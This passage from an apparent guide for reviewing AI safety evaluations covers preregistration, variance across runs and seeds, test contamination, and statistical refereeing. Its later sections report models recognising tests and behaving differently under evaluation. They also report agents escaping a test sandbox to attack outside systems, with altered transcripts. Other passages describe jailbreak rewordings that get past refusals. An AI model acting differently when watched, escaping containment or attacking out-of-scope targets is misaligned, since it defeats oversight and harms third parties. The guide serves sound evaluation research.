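### What to ask authors, and what a written plan settles

Vaccaro proposes a template for preregistration, the practice of publicly recording the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. It asks for the exact prompts and model versions, and also for the history of pilot tests. A reviewer can put much the same questions to the authors of a finished report:

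- How many comparisons could have supported this claim, and what are the p-values for all of them?
- Which comparison did you choose as the main one, and when?
- How many prompts, grader instructions and settings did you try, and had you seen the results when you chose?
- How many checkpoints or variants did you score on this test, and did you retest the chosen one on new items?
- Which responses did you exclude, and did you write the rule before you saw them?

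A dated plan answers most of these questions. Before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues registered a main hypothesis, that their forecasts of misbehaviour would beat the previous model's rates. They also registered a secondary one, that their forecasts would beat those based on OpenAI's existing tests. The data did not support the main hypothesis (p = 0.66), and because the plan was on record, the researchers could not quietly present the secondary hypothesis as the main one.

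The p-value for the secondary hypothesis was 0.135 with the original forecasts. It fell to 0.006 after the researchers improved their method and filed a new plan, both before seeing the outcomes. They then found an error that had made the existing tests look worse, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. Because they corrected it after seeing the outcomes, they say the result is not confirmatory. Without the filed plans, readers could have seen only a significant result.

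Authors can still change a plan if they record why. Gringras found that the registered test items for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, did not measure it. Gringras added a suitable set in an addendum and kept the original items as a control.

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", and according to *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, AI research venues do not require it.

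Preregistration also offers less protection with language models than with people, because a researcher can query the model privately, find a prompt that gives the desired answer, and only then register the plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to a procedure before the next suitable model is released, then running it on that model. In one test, they asked models whether peer reviews written in 2020, before public chatbots, were AI-generated. When a combination of prompt and settings led one model to label at least 3% of these reviews as AI-generated, the same combination did not do so with the next model 73.9% of the time.

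The second test, on food diaries, gave a similar figure of 72.7%, but it is weaker evidence. It counted a false effect whenever a model gave the desired answer for at least 53 of 100 pairs, when the correct number was 50. A model guessing at random would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so chance could explain most of the failures to repeat.

A developer needs to know whether the current model is safe before the next one is available. It can keep some items unused until the prompts, grader and checkpoint are final, then run the registered analysis on them once.

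## Check how results vary between repeated runs and training seeds

The invented report covers only one model trained by the new method, with one wording of each item and one attempt at it. Model B might respond differently to the same prompt a second time, and a user might phrase the request another way. A second model trained by the same method might also be more or less safe than B. The kind of repetition a developer needs depends on the claim it wants to make.

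| Claim | What the developer has to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model B fails on 10% of attempts at these 200 items | Attempts at each item |
| Model B fails on about 10% of similar requests | Items, from new templates |
| Model B is as safe when users reword requests or its software changes | Wordings and test environments |
| The new training method makes models safer | Training runs, by both methods |

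### Why more attempts cannot replace more items

Miller's split of the variance, into differences between items (σ_b²) and the model's inconsistency on a single item (σ_w²), gives a formula for planning repeats. With n independent items and K attempts at each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nK)

Only the second term depends on K. For a failure rate of 10%, the two variances add up to 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. If 0.06 of that comes from differences between items, model B's standard error is 2.1 points with one attempt at each of the 200 items and 1.8 points with five. More attempts per item can't reduce it below 1.7 points, but one attempt at each of 400 items would reduce it to 1.5.

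Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five attempts at each problem. On average, 80% of problems had the same result all five times, so repetition had little variation to average out. Unlimited attempts would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. The gain would probably be larger at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

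Zhou and colleagues also show that treating five attempts at each of 99 problems as 495 independent items makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. A reviewer can catch this error by checking whether the sample size used to calculate the interval is the number of items or the number of attempts.

Some developers run the whole test several times and report the standard deviation of the scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this measure ignores variation between items. If a model fails the same items on every run, the error bar has zero width.

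Repeated attempts are more useful for comparing two models on the same items, because much of the variation in item difficulty cancels out. Wang compared many pairs of models on capability tests and found that luck in single attempts usually added more variance to the paired difference than the choice of items did. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by about 8 points for a significant result if each problem is attempted once. Averaging over many attempts lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. If luck in single attempts caused two-thirds of the variance in the difference between A and B, five attempts per item would cut the paired standard error from 1.8 points to about 1.3, without accounting for shared templates.

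If new items cost nothing, one attempt at each would always be the best use of a fixed number of attempts. When items are expensive, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of attempts per item is

K = √((σ_w² / σ_b²) × (cost of an item / cost of an attempt))

K is 5 with the variances assumed for model B and items that cost 50 times as much as an attempt. On their own benchmark, they found that the main reason to repeat attempts was to estimate the two variances, which took only two or three attempts.

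### How often models change their minds about refusing

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. These seeds affect only the random sampling of words, so the model itself stayed the same. A grader model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the grader, the label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model.

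When a larger Llama model graded Llama 3.1 8B's responses, the result of a single attempt matched the majority result of 20 attempts on 92.5% of prompts. Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once misclassifies about 7.5% of prompts.

This benchmark is partly circular, because the single attempt is one of the 20 that make up the majority. The 92.5% is the average share of attempts that belong to the majority, and as Larsen notes, agreement reaches 100% by construction when all 20 are used. If a model picked between two labels at random with equal probability, a new attempt would match any fixed label half the time, but an attempt drawn from the 20 would match their majority 59% of the time on average. With only five attempts, the figure is 69%. This affects Larsen's single-temperature results, which use five attempts and show agreement of 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature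 1.

The majority label is also the wrong standard for a failure rate. If a model complies with a request in 8 of 20 attempts, the majority label is a refusal, but the model still gives a harmful answer 40% of the time. One attempt per prompt can't measure that rate for a particular prompt, but it does give an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate, because lucky and unlucky attempts tend to cancel. From the 92.5% figure, the within-item variance is at most about 0.925 × 0.075, or 0.07, so luck in single attempts adds at most 0.9 percentage points of standard error to a failure rate measured on 876 prompts. Larsen's results are a good reason to repeat attempts before calling any individual prompt safe, but a much weaker reason to distrust an overall failure rate from one run of a large test.

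Some of the instability came from the grader. Even at temperature 0, Qwen 2.5's responses often varied between seeds, probably because of small rounding differences in the hardware. All five seeds gave exactly the same text on only 154 prompts, and on 9 of those the grader gave the identical responses different labels. Instability also depended heavily on the subject. Fewer than 16 of the 20 attempts had the same label on 89% of the 112 copyright requests, but on none of the 15 self-harm requests.

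Larsen's models are small and old by late 2026, and there seems to be no equivalent study of refusals by the newest frontier models. The nearest evidence is about how reliably agents complete tasks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, running each task five times. The same agent often succeeded at a task in one run and failed in another. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which included consistency between runs, improved only slightly.

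*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports repeated runs of a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, which explicitly refused 46% of direct harmful requests on average. But the researchers had only the number of refusals in each run, so they couldn't tell whether the model refused the same requests each time. If it refused 46% in each of three runs, the share it refused every time could be anything from 0% to 46%. A table of results by request and run would have shown the actual share.

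### Changes to the prompt or the test environment

Repeating a prompt, however many times, doesn't show how the model responds to a different wording. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) made small changes that preserved the meaning of prompts GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o normally refuse. Both models refused more than 94% of the reworded prompts, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one rewording that was not refused. Refusals were least consistent for requests for text such as ransomware notes, while requests for working malware were always refused.

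The average success rate and the "at least once" rate are compatible, and a reviewer should expect to see both. If every rewording had a 4% chance of getting past the refusal, ten independent rewordings would succeed at least once for 34% of prompts. The average describes ordinary users who each phrase a request once, while the "at least once" rate is closer to the risk from someone who keeps trying. The "at least once" rate rises with the number of rewordings, so it is hard to interpret unless the developer reports that number.

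Agents also face changes in the software around them. The Princeton researchers reworded instructions, changed data formats and simulated faults. Agents often handled faults such as timeouts well, but trivial rewording could still make them fail.

Averaging is only appropriate for some of these changes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats rewordings as a random sample, provided that they all test the same thing, so averaging over more of them reduces the error. Temperature and scoring method are choices, and more attempts at one setting don't show the effect of another. If model B failed 8% of the time at its default temperature and 14% at a higher one, the developer should report both figures instead of an 11% average, which would describe neither setting.

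### Treat each training run as one observation

Training starts from random initial weights and usually presents the data in a random order, so a second run of the same method would produce a different model. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish claims about an "artifact", meaning one trained model, from claims about the "procedure" that produced it. They trained BERT, an early language model, 25 times so that researchers could test claims about the procedure.

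Suppose the developer trains two more models by the new method, changing only the training seed. The three models, including B, fail on 12, 20 and 34 of the 200 items, or 6%, 10% and 17%. A common mistake is to pool the responses. That gives 66 failures in 600, or 11%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.11 × 0.89 / 600) = 2.5 points

The interval runs from 8.5% to 13.5% and excludes model A's 15%, so the new method looks better.

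But the developer has only three observations of the method. The three rates have a mean of 11% and a standard deviation of 5.6 points. The correct multiplier for three observations is 4.30, from the t distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the margin is

4.30 × 5.6 / √3 = 13.8 points

The interval now runs from below zero to about 25%, which includes 15%, so the data don't support the claim about the method. The negative lower limit also shows how crude any interval from three models is.

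The pooled margin is wrong because it would shrink towards zero as the developer added more items, even if the three models' true rates were 6%, 10% and 17%. Luck with the items doesn't explain the spread. If all three models had the same true rate and the 600 responses were independent, rates this far apart would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

Even the wider margin doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of test items. All three models attempted the same 200 items, so an unusually hard set would raise all three rates together. Sellam and colleagues account for this by resampling the training runs and the test items separately, then recalculating the result each time.

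Model A is also a single training run. If both methods produce models that vary this much, two models trained by the same method would differ by about 6 points on average, more than the 5-point gap between A and B. With that spread, detecting a true 5-point improvement with 80% power would take about 20 models per method. The first few extra runs help the most. Going from three models to five would halve the 13.8-point margin if the standard deviation stayed the same.

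### The spread in recent alignment experiments

A standard deviation of 5.6 points is only an assumption, but published experiments have found differences of similar size. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned (further trained) two small models on harmless data, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, the same recipe produced one model that fulfilled 73% of 440 unsafe requests and another that fulfilled 82%. Some of that gap came from random word choice in the responses. The main finding, that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful, still held in every case.

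The most detailed measurement comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 models of one billion parameters, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a large body of text. The researchers then gave every model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models. The choice of pretraining data explained 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse jailbreaks, the pretraining run explained 32%, and the seed of the later safety training explained 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the interval for the pretraining run's share is 16% to 59%.

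A single model's result had a standard error of 3.4 points as an estimate of the average for models trained on the same data. Averaging three pretraining runs reduced this to 2.0. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because those averages included the models being compared.

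Fixing the seed does not eliminate variation between training runs. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, and small differences in computation made the new models vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks. Their failures matched the original's only slightly better than did those of models trained with a new seed. The unit of analysis is therefore the training run, even when runs share a seed.

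With only two runs, researchers can easily misread a difference between seeds. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Of 12 open models, two showed a significant effect with both seeds and three with only one seed. But significance with only one seed doesn't prove that the two seeds differ. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the effects were 1.34 (p = 0.205) and 2.29 (p = 0.010) on a 10-point scale, and chance could easily explain that gap. Llama 3.3 70B had effects of 0.33 and −0.37, so a researcher who ran only one seed could have reported an effect in either direction.

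In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested methods that train a model to give similar answers to related inputs. They used five seeds for most models. The standard deviation of the effects was often larger than the average effect, so they mainly reported the share of runs in which misalignment fell. Sycophancy fell in only about a quarter of runs. That share doesn't reflect the size of each change, and runs that start from the same model are not independent evidence about other models. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average on the original Llama models but hardly changed on the versions already trained to follow instructions, a difference that more seeds for one of these models would not have revealed.

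*DACE* (2026), which trains an attacking and a defending model against each other, reports variation between seeds well. It gives the result for each of three training seeds, and their mean and standard deviation. Its main safety gains over a rival method were 10 to 100 times the standard deviation between seeds. On a test of whether models answer harmless requests, the methods differed by 0.03 points, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.23, and *DACE* treats the difference as noise. With three runs per method and a similar spread in each, a difference has to exceed about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level.

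A mean alone doesn't show how much results varied between runs. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes its results as means over three runs with different random seeds. A mean of 11%, for example, could come from rates of 10%, 11% and 12% or from 1%, 11% and 21%. Reviewers should ask for the result of each run. They should also ask what the seed controlled, because "three seeds" can mean three trained models or one model that answered the questions three times.

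### When the developer can train the model only once

Repeating a frontier training run just to measure its variation is rarely practical. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models of 7 billion parameters. Each model took about 15,000 hours of computing on an A100, a chip from 2020, and frontier models take far more.

If the new method changes only the later safety training, the developer may be able to repeat just that cheaper stage, starting from one pretrained model and applying the old and new methods several times each. This supports a claim about the method on that pretrained model, but doesn't show how the method would work after another pretraining run. In Chang and colleagues' data, the later stage accounted for only about 37% of the variance between models trained on the same data.

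Another option is to train several smaller models with each method. This gives some idea of how much results vary between seeds, but the effect can change with model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment with both seeds only in models above 200 billion parameters, so a researcher who repeated the experiment many times on small models could have missed it.

Saved checkpoints from the single run may also help show whether a test is noisy, and comparing them requires no extra training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models of one billion parameters, varying the initial weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks that varied more between these models also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. But the benchmarks measured capability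 rather than safety, and the correlation doesn't mean that the two kinds of variation are equally large. Checkpoints from one run could also share a weakness that another run would not have.

Sampling more responses from the finished model is the weakest substitute for retraining it with several seeds. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for making models both safe and helpful, used this substitute because retraining every model would have taken too many resources. It sampled five responses to each of 50 prompts from models that were already trained. The results varied little, but the paper says that this does not replace retraining.

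If none of these options is available, the developer can narrow the claim. A decision to release model B depends on the safety of B, which the developer can measure without training a second model. In the invented report, the developer could write: "Model B failed on 10% of these items and model A on 15%. We trained only one model with the new method, so we cannot separate its effect from chance variation between training runs." A reviewer should ask for this change whenever a developer credits a method with the result of a single run.

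The narrower claim also applies only until the developer retrains the model. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates on each of their models. The same template was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the seed of the later training, but in just 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data. After retraining, the developer therefore has to search for jailbreaks again as well as rerun the old test.

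## Check whether the model has seen the test

Anyone can download the test set in the invented report. If the developer trained model B on those 200 items, or on close copies of them, B's 10% failure rate only measures how it handles requests like those in its training data, and users will mostly send other requests.

### Pretraining, safety training and recognition

Test items can enter the pretraining data. This usually raises the score on a capability test, because web pages often give the answers along with the questions. On a safety test, it can raise or lower the score. A page that pairs harmful requests with refusals would teach a model to refuse, while a forum post that shows off a successful jailbreak would teach it to comply. Tests of dangerous knowledge, such as virology questions, have an answer key, so contamination there makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

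Safety training has a more predictable effect. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and public benchmarks are a convenient source of these requests. If the training includes the test prompts, the failure rate on those prompts falls even if the model gets no better at refusing other harmful requests.

A developer can train on test items by accident, because safety benchmarks borrow from one another. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) pooled requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and dropped 183 near-duplicates to reach a final set of 875. The researchers also used JailbreakBench as a separate check, after removing 45 of its 100 items because they overlapped with earlier sets. Developers who train on AdvBench and then test on JailbreakBench may therefore be testing partly on their own training data. Developers can also overfit to a benchmark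 without training on its items. Bean and colleagues point out that choosing methods for years by their score on one benchmark has much the same effect as contamination.

Even if a model hasn't seen the test items before, it may recognize that it is being tested, perhaps because the scenario is contrived. If it then behaves better than it would in real use, the measured failure rate is too low. The measured rate can also be too high. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment.

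### Why a narrow interval gives no protection

Suppose B fails on 10% of the public items but would fail on 20% of similar requests it has never seen. With 200 public items, the Wilson interval is 6.6% to 14.9%. With 2,000, it would be narrower, 8.8% to 11.4%, but would still exclude the 20% failure rate on unseen requests.

*RefusalBench* (2025) gives a formal version of this argument. Let Δ be the amount by which contamination shifts the expected score, and let ε be a smaller error that readers could tolerate. A fixed test of n independent items then misses by more than ε with a probability of at least

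1 − 2exp(−2n(Δ − ε)²)

For a 10-point shift and a 5-point tolerance, this formula gives a probability of a miss of at least 26% with 200 items and at least 98.7% with 1,000. The formula is very conservative for small tests. In B's case, the actual probability with 200 items is about 98%.

### How large the bias can be

Most safety benchmarks are easy to train on. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 test known risks in predetermined ways, such as with a fixed list of jailbreaks. Few studies have directly measured how much training on these tests biases the results.

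Young tested the ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 prompts written for the study. Every model was less accurate on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. The most accurate model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%.

Part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts but only 10 of the new ones were harmless conversations, which most of the guardrails correctly let through. Reviewers can use the published totals to work out how often each guardrail caught the harmful prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones, so the harmless conversations explain nearly all of its 26-point gap. They don't explain the gap for Qwen3Guard, which caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and only 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones.

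Training on the public prompts could have caused that drop, but so could a difference in difficulty. The public prompts often state the harm outright, while many of the new ones hide it behind a business or research purpose. Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination. The study also tested small models that classify requests, and chat models may behave differently.

The best evidence on how much contamination raises scores comes from capability tests, where researchers can contaminate a model on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six complete benchmarks (13,735 examples in all). On those benchmarks, the clean version averaged 42.5% and the contaminated version 53.3%. The gap was 18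 points on one mathematics competition and zero on another, so a reviewer can't correct for contamination by subtracting a standard amount.

### Release dates and data statements

The easiest check is to compare the date the test became public with the date training ended. The reviewer needs the end date of the safety training as well as the pretraining cutoff, because safety training comes later and may use newer data. If the test items were written after both stages ended, the model can't have trained on them.

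According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI built two of its alignment tests after the model had finished training. One measures whether the model tries to get round a blocked command, and the other whether it works around a warning. In each fixed jailbreak test, half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI states it had not used to generate training data. Reporting the refusal rate separately for each half would help check for contamination and would need no new runs.

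Checking dates does not catch new test items made from old material. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, give the example of a private medical test written from published case reports, which may have been in the model's training data. In Bean and colleagues' review, 42.6% of the benchmarks took at least some items from earlier benchmarks. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that even a benchmark with restricted access can leak into training through copies or distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs.

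Developers often don't know what their data contain, so Angulo and colleagues propose a short disclosure form on which "unknown" is a valid answer. Their taxonomy has five types of contamination: exposure to the test items, their sources, later events that reveal the answers, the items' general pattern, and answers found during the test. Two outside coders checked 41 documents, including developers' releases and evaluation papers, and found none that addressed all five. The coders often disagreed about which questions applied to a document, with a median kappa of 0.21, so the audit's more detailed percentages are unreliable.

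### Marker strings and text-overlap searches

Some benchmark authors add a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else, to their files. Developers can remove every document that contains it from their training data, and outsiders can test whether a finished model can complete it. A model that completes the string was almost certainly trained on the files or a copy. Failure to complete it is only weak evidence that the model wasn't, because a model can learn from a document without memorizing every string in it. The method also misses prompts that were copied without the string, for example into a blog post.

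An overlap search looks for long runs of words that appear in both the test items and the training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* cites searches that flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks for GPT-3, and over 16% of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, for Llama 2. A match doesn't prove that the score changed. For example, the training data may contain a reading test's passage but not its questions.

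Overlap searches also miss paraphrases and translations. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model trained on rephrased test items reached scores comparable to GPT-4's.

Only the developer can search the training data of a closed model, but an outside reviewer can compare the test with other public safety sets, using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. The researchers found the 183 near-duplicates this way. The comparison takes little computing, and the reviewer learns which other datasets to ask the developer about.

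### Reworded items

If B memorized the wording of the items, it should fail more often on reworded versions. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the kinds of changes before scoring, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra clause, and reporting results for both the original and reworded items with intervals. Each reworded item has an original, so the analyst can use a paired test.

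This check can miss contamination if the safety training used many variants of each template, because the new versions would then resemble B's training data too. It can also raise a false alarm if a developer kept only prompts that B had refused, because B's low failure rate on the originals is then partly luck, and almost any rewording will produce more failures. Rewording can also change how dangerous a request sounds, so someone who doesn't know the results should check that both versions are requests for the same thing.

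### A fresh set built to the same specification

The most informative of these checks also takes the most work. An evaluator writes new items that cover the same categories in the same proportions, uses the same grader, and keeps the items private. Suppose B fails on 20 of the 200 public items and 20 of 100 new ones. Its failure rate is 10 points higher on the new items, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 19.5 points, calculated by combining the two Wilson intervals.

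The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation if the items are independent. If both sets have 10 variants per template and a correlation of 0.2 between variants, the interval includes zero. The new set should therefore use as many different templates as possible.

Even a gap that chance can't explain might exist because the new items are harder. Their writers may know more recent jailbreaks, or may have discarded drafts that seemed too easy. A model that had seen neither set would then also fail more often on the new one.

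An older model can serve as a control if all of its training ended before the public items appeared. Suppose model A meets this condition and failed on 15% of the public items. The evaluator now runs it on the new ones.

| | 200 public items | 100 new items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Model A, if the new items are no harder | 15% | 15% | 0 points |
| Model A, if the new items are harder | 15% | 25% | 10 points |

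If A fails on 25% of the new items, a difference in difficulty can explain B's whole gap, and B is still 5 percentage points better than A. If A fails on 15%, difficulty is a poor explanation and contamination is much more likely. That result also undermines the developer's main claim, because B fails more often than A on requests that neither has seen.

With only 100 new items, the difference between the two models' gaps has a margin of error of about 12 points, treating all the results as independent, so an excess of 10 points could still be chance. With 400 new items, the margin would be about 8 points. A control model that fails on almost everything, or almost nothing, would show little gap even if the new items were much harder. If A had also trained on the public items, its gap would include its own contamination and could hide B's.

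Developers of a new benchmark can write all the items at once, choose a third of the templates at random, and withhold every item made from them. The public and private items then differ in difficulty only by chance. Splitting by item instead of by template would put close copies of the private items in the public set.

If B's safety training used prompts in the same style as a fresh test set, B may do well on the new items and badly on requests in other styles. Angulo and colleagues conclude that withholding a test prevents only exposure to the items themselves. The set may also not stay private for long. An evaluator who runs it through a developer's ordinary service sends the developer every prompt, so the developer needs to agree not to store the prompts or train on them.

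An AI agent can also find answers while the test is running, for example by searching the web or looking through files left in the test environment. This can happen in one run and not the next, so a reviewer needs the run's logs. Logs may not be enough if the agent can break out of the environment. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on hacking tasks broke out and attacked outside systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key, and investigators found that the transcripts had been altered.

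### NIST's withheld tests and the price of secrecy

In July 2026, NIST (2026) published the plan for its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that tests models on data it does not release. Organizations can take part as data providers, which contribute an original dataset that others can't access and a task to perform on it, or as model providers, which submit a model for NIST to run on the withheld data. NIST publishes each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

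The programme launched with three tests and results from one model, and its first phase will accept only a few more of each. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. The first three tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, so none measures how often a language model behaves harmfully. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, because the programme has so few of either.

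The design could work for safety tests, but keeping the items secret means outsiders can't check whether they are realistic, whether the answer key is right, or whether 200 items come from 20 templates. Young's study has this problem on a small scale. It withholds the detailed templates for its new attacks to prevent misuse, so readers can't judge how much harder those attacks are than the public prompts.

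Evaluators can reduce that drawback without publishing the whole test. They can publish the specification, the prompt-free file of item results described earlier, and a random sample of items, which they then retire. An independent reviewer can read the remaining items under a confidentiality agreement.

### Tests that the model recognizes

These checks don't detect when a model recognizes a test from its style. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, evaluators can treat the test much like a contaminated one. OpenAI uses another model to search for such reasoning in the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out its answer.

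OpenAI also simulated deployment, as in the forecasts described earlier, by running GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra had 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. On tasks where neither model mentioned an evaluation, the drop was about 57%, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement, although unstated awareness still could.

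Recognition was much more common when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested for deception and sabotage. In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo tested for only three days and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

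The UK AI Security Institute had the opposite concern. In its simulated hacking tasks, Astra attacked targets outside the assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they said it couldn't. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks these targets only when it correctly concludes that they are simulated, the counts overstate how often it would attack real ones.

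Counting only the runs in which a model says it is being tested probably misses many in which it recognizes the test. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 has significant awareness of being evaluated and does not always state it. For an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic chose not to publish full results from a set of extreme scenarios, such as one designed to tempt the model into blackmail. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explained that the model had often said it was being tested. Because the set contained many variants of only three scenarios, Anthropic expected the model to recognize the other variants too, even when it didn't say so. Excluding only the runs with stated awareness would therefore not have fixed the results.

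A developer should report how often the model recognized the test, and its failure rate with and without recognition. Suppose B showed awareness on half of the 200 items and failed on 2% of those and 18% of the rest. The overall rate is still 10%, but 18% may be closer to its behaviour in real use. However, 18% may be too high if the items B recognized were the most blatant requests, which it would refuse anywhere. To check, the developer can rewrite the recognized items to look like ordinary use, without changing the requests, and run B again.

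## What statistical referees achieved in medical journals

Medical journals have published similar errors for decades, and some have appointed statistical referees to catch them. A statistical referee checks a paper's design, analysis and statistical reporting, while the other reviewers judge it as experts in its subject. *Statistical Reviewing for Medical Journals* (Altman, 1998) lists errors that also occur in safety evaluations, such as running an unpaired test on paired data, counting the wrong unit, and giving a confidence interval for each group but none for the difference. In one trial that confused patients with legs, the apparent death rate after a year was 22% when counted by patient and 16% when counted by leg.

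Other authors treat a small trial as proof that two treatments are equal. Altman describes a comparison of two treatments for internal bleeding. The researchers calculated that they needed 900 patients per group to detect an improvement from 85% to 90%, but set a target of only 100 patients. The treatments worked in 84% and 90% of cases, and the researchers called them equally effective. The correct confidence interval for the difference ran from −7 to 19 percentage points.

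Altman's explanation is that most people who analyse medical data don't understand statistics well enough, and that the reviewers of their papers generally know no more. If so, adding a statistician to the review should help, but there is surprisingly little evidence that it does.

### Early before-and-after studies

In 1966, Schor and Karten reported that 28% of 149 papers from ten medical journals were statistically acceptable. According to Altman, they repeated the assessment on a smaller sample after the *Journal of the American Medical Association* introduced statistical refereeing, and found 74% acceptable. At another journal, the acceptable share rose from 35% to 70%. The samples contained different papers, so better authors or stricter editors could explain part of the rise.

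Gardner and Bond avoided that problem in 1990 by judging both the submitted and published versions of 45 papers that the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) had published in early 1988. According to Smith (1990) in *Journalology*, 5 of the 45 were acceptable on submission and 38 on publication. At least 33 papers went from unacceptable to acceptable, which is far too many for chance to explain. But the study had no control group. Ordinary reviewers and editors had also worked on these papers, and some authors might have corrected their errors without a statistician.

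As late as 1998, Altman knew of no other direct evidence.

### Three randomised trials at one journal

The only randomised trials of statistical refereeing seem to be three at *Medicina Clínica*, a weekly Spanish journal of internal medicine. Overlapping teams ran all three, and the statistician Erik Cobo took part in each.

In the first trial, *Effect of statistical review on manuscript quality in Medicina Clínica (Barcelona)*, Arnau, Cobo and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned papers to clinical reviewers with or without a statistical referee. Two raters who didn't know which group each paper was in scored how much it improved between submission and publication. In the 43 papers analysed, adding a statistical referee raised the improvement score by 1.35 points, with a 95% interval of −0.45 to 3.16. Some papers in the clinical group had also gone to a statistical expert. When the researchers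 took this into account, the interval became 0.3 to 3.7. That analysis is weaker because it gives up the benefit of random assignment. Whoever called in the extra experts may have done so for the papers with the most room to improve.

*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) describes the second, larger trial. The editors sent 131 of 327 submissions for review, and the researchers randomised 129 of these to four groups. All 129 went to clinical reviewers, usually two. The first group also got a statistical referee. For the second, the journal suggested a reporting guideline to the clinical reviewers. The third group got both, and the fourth got neither. A reporting guideline lists what a paper of a given type should contain, such as how the researchers chose their sample size.

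Two raters scored the first and last versions of each paper on 36 items, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), so the total could range from 36 to 180. The items included the study design, the confidence intervals and the tone of the conclusions. The researchers analysed 115 papers, whose first versions scored 84.5 on average.

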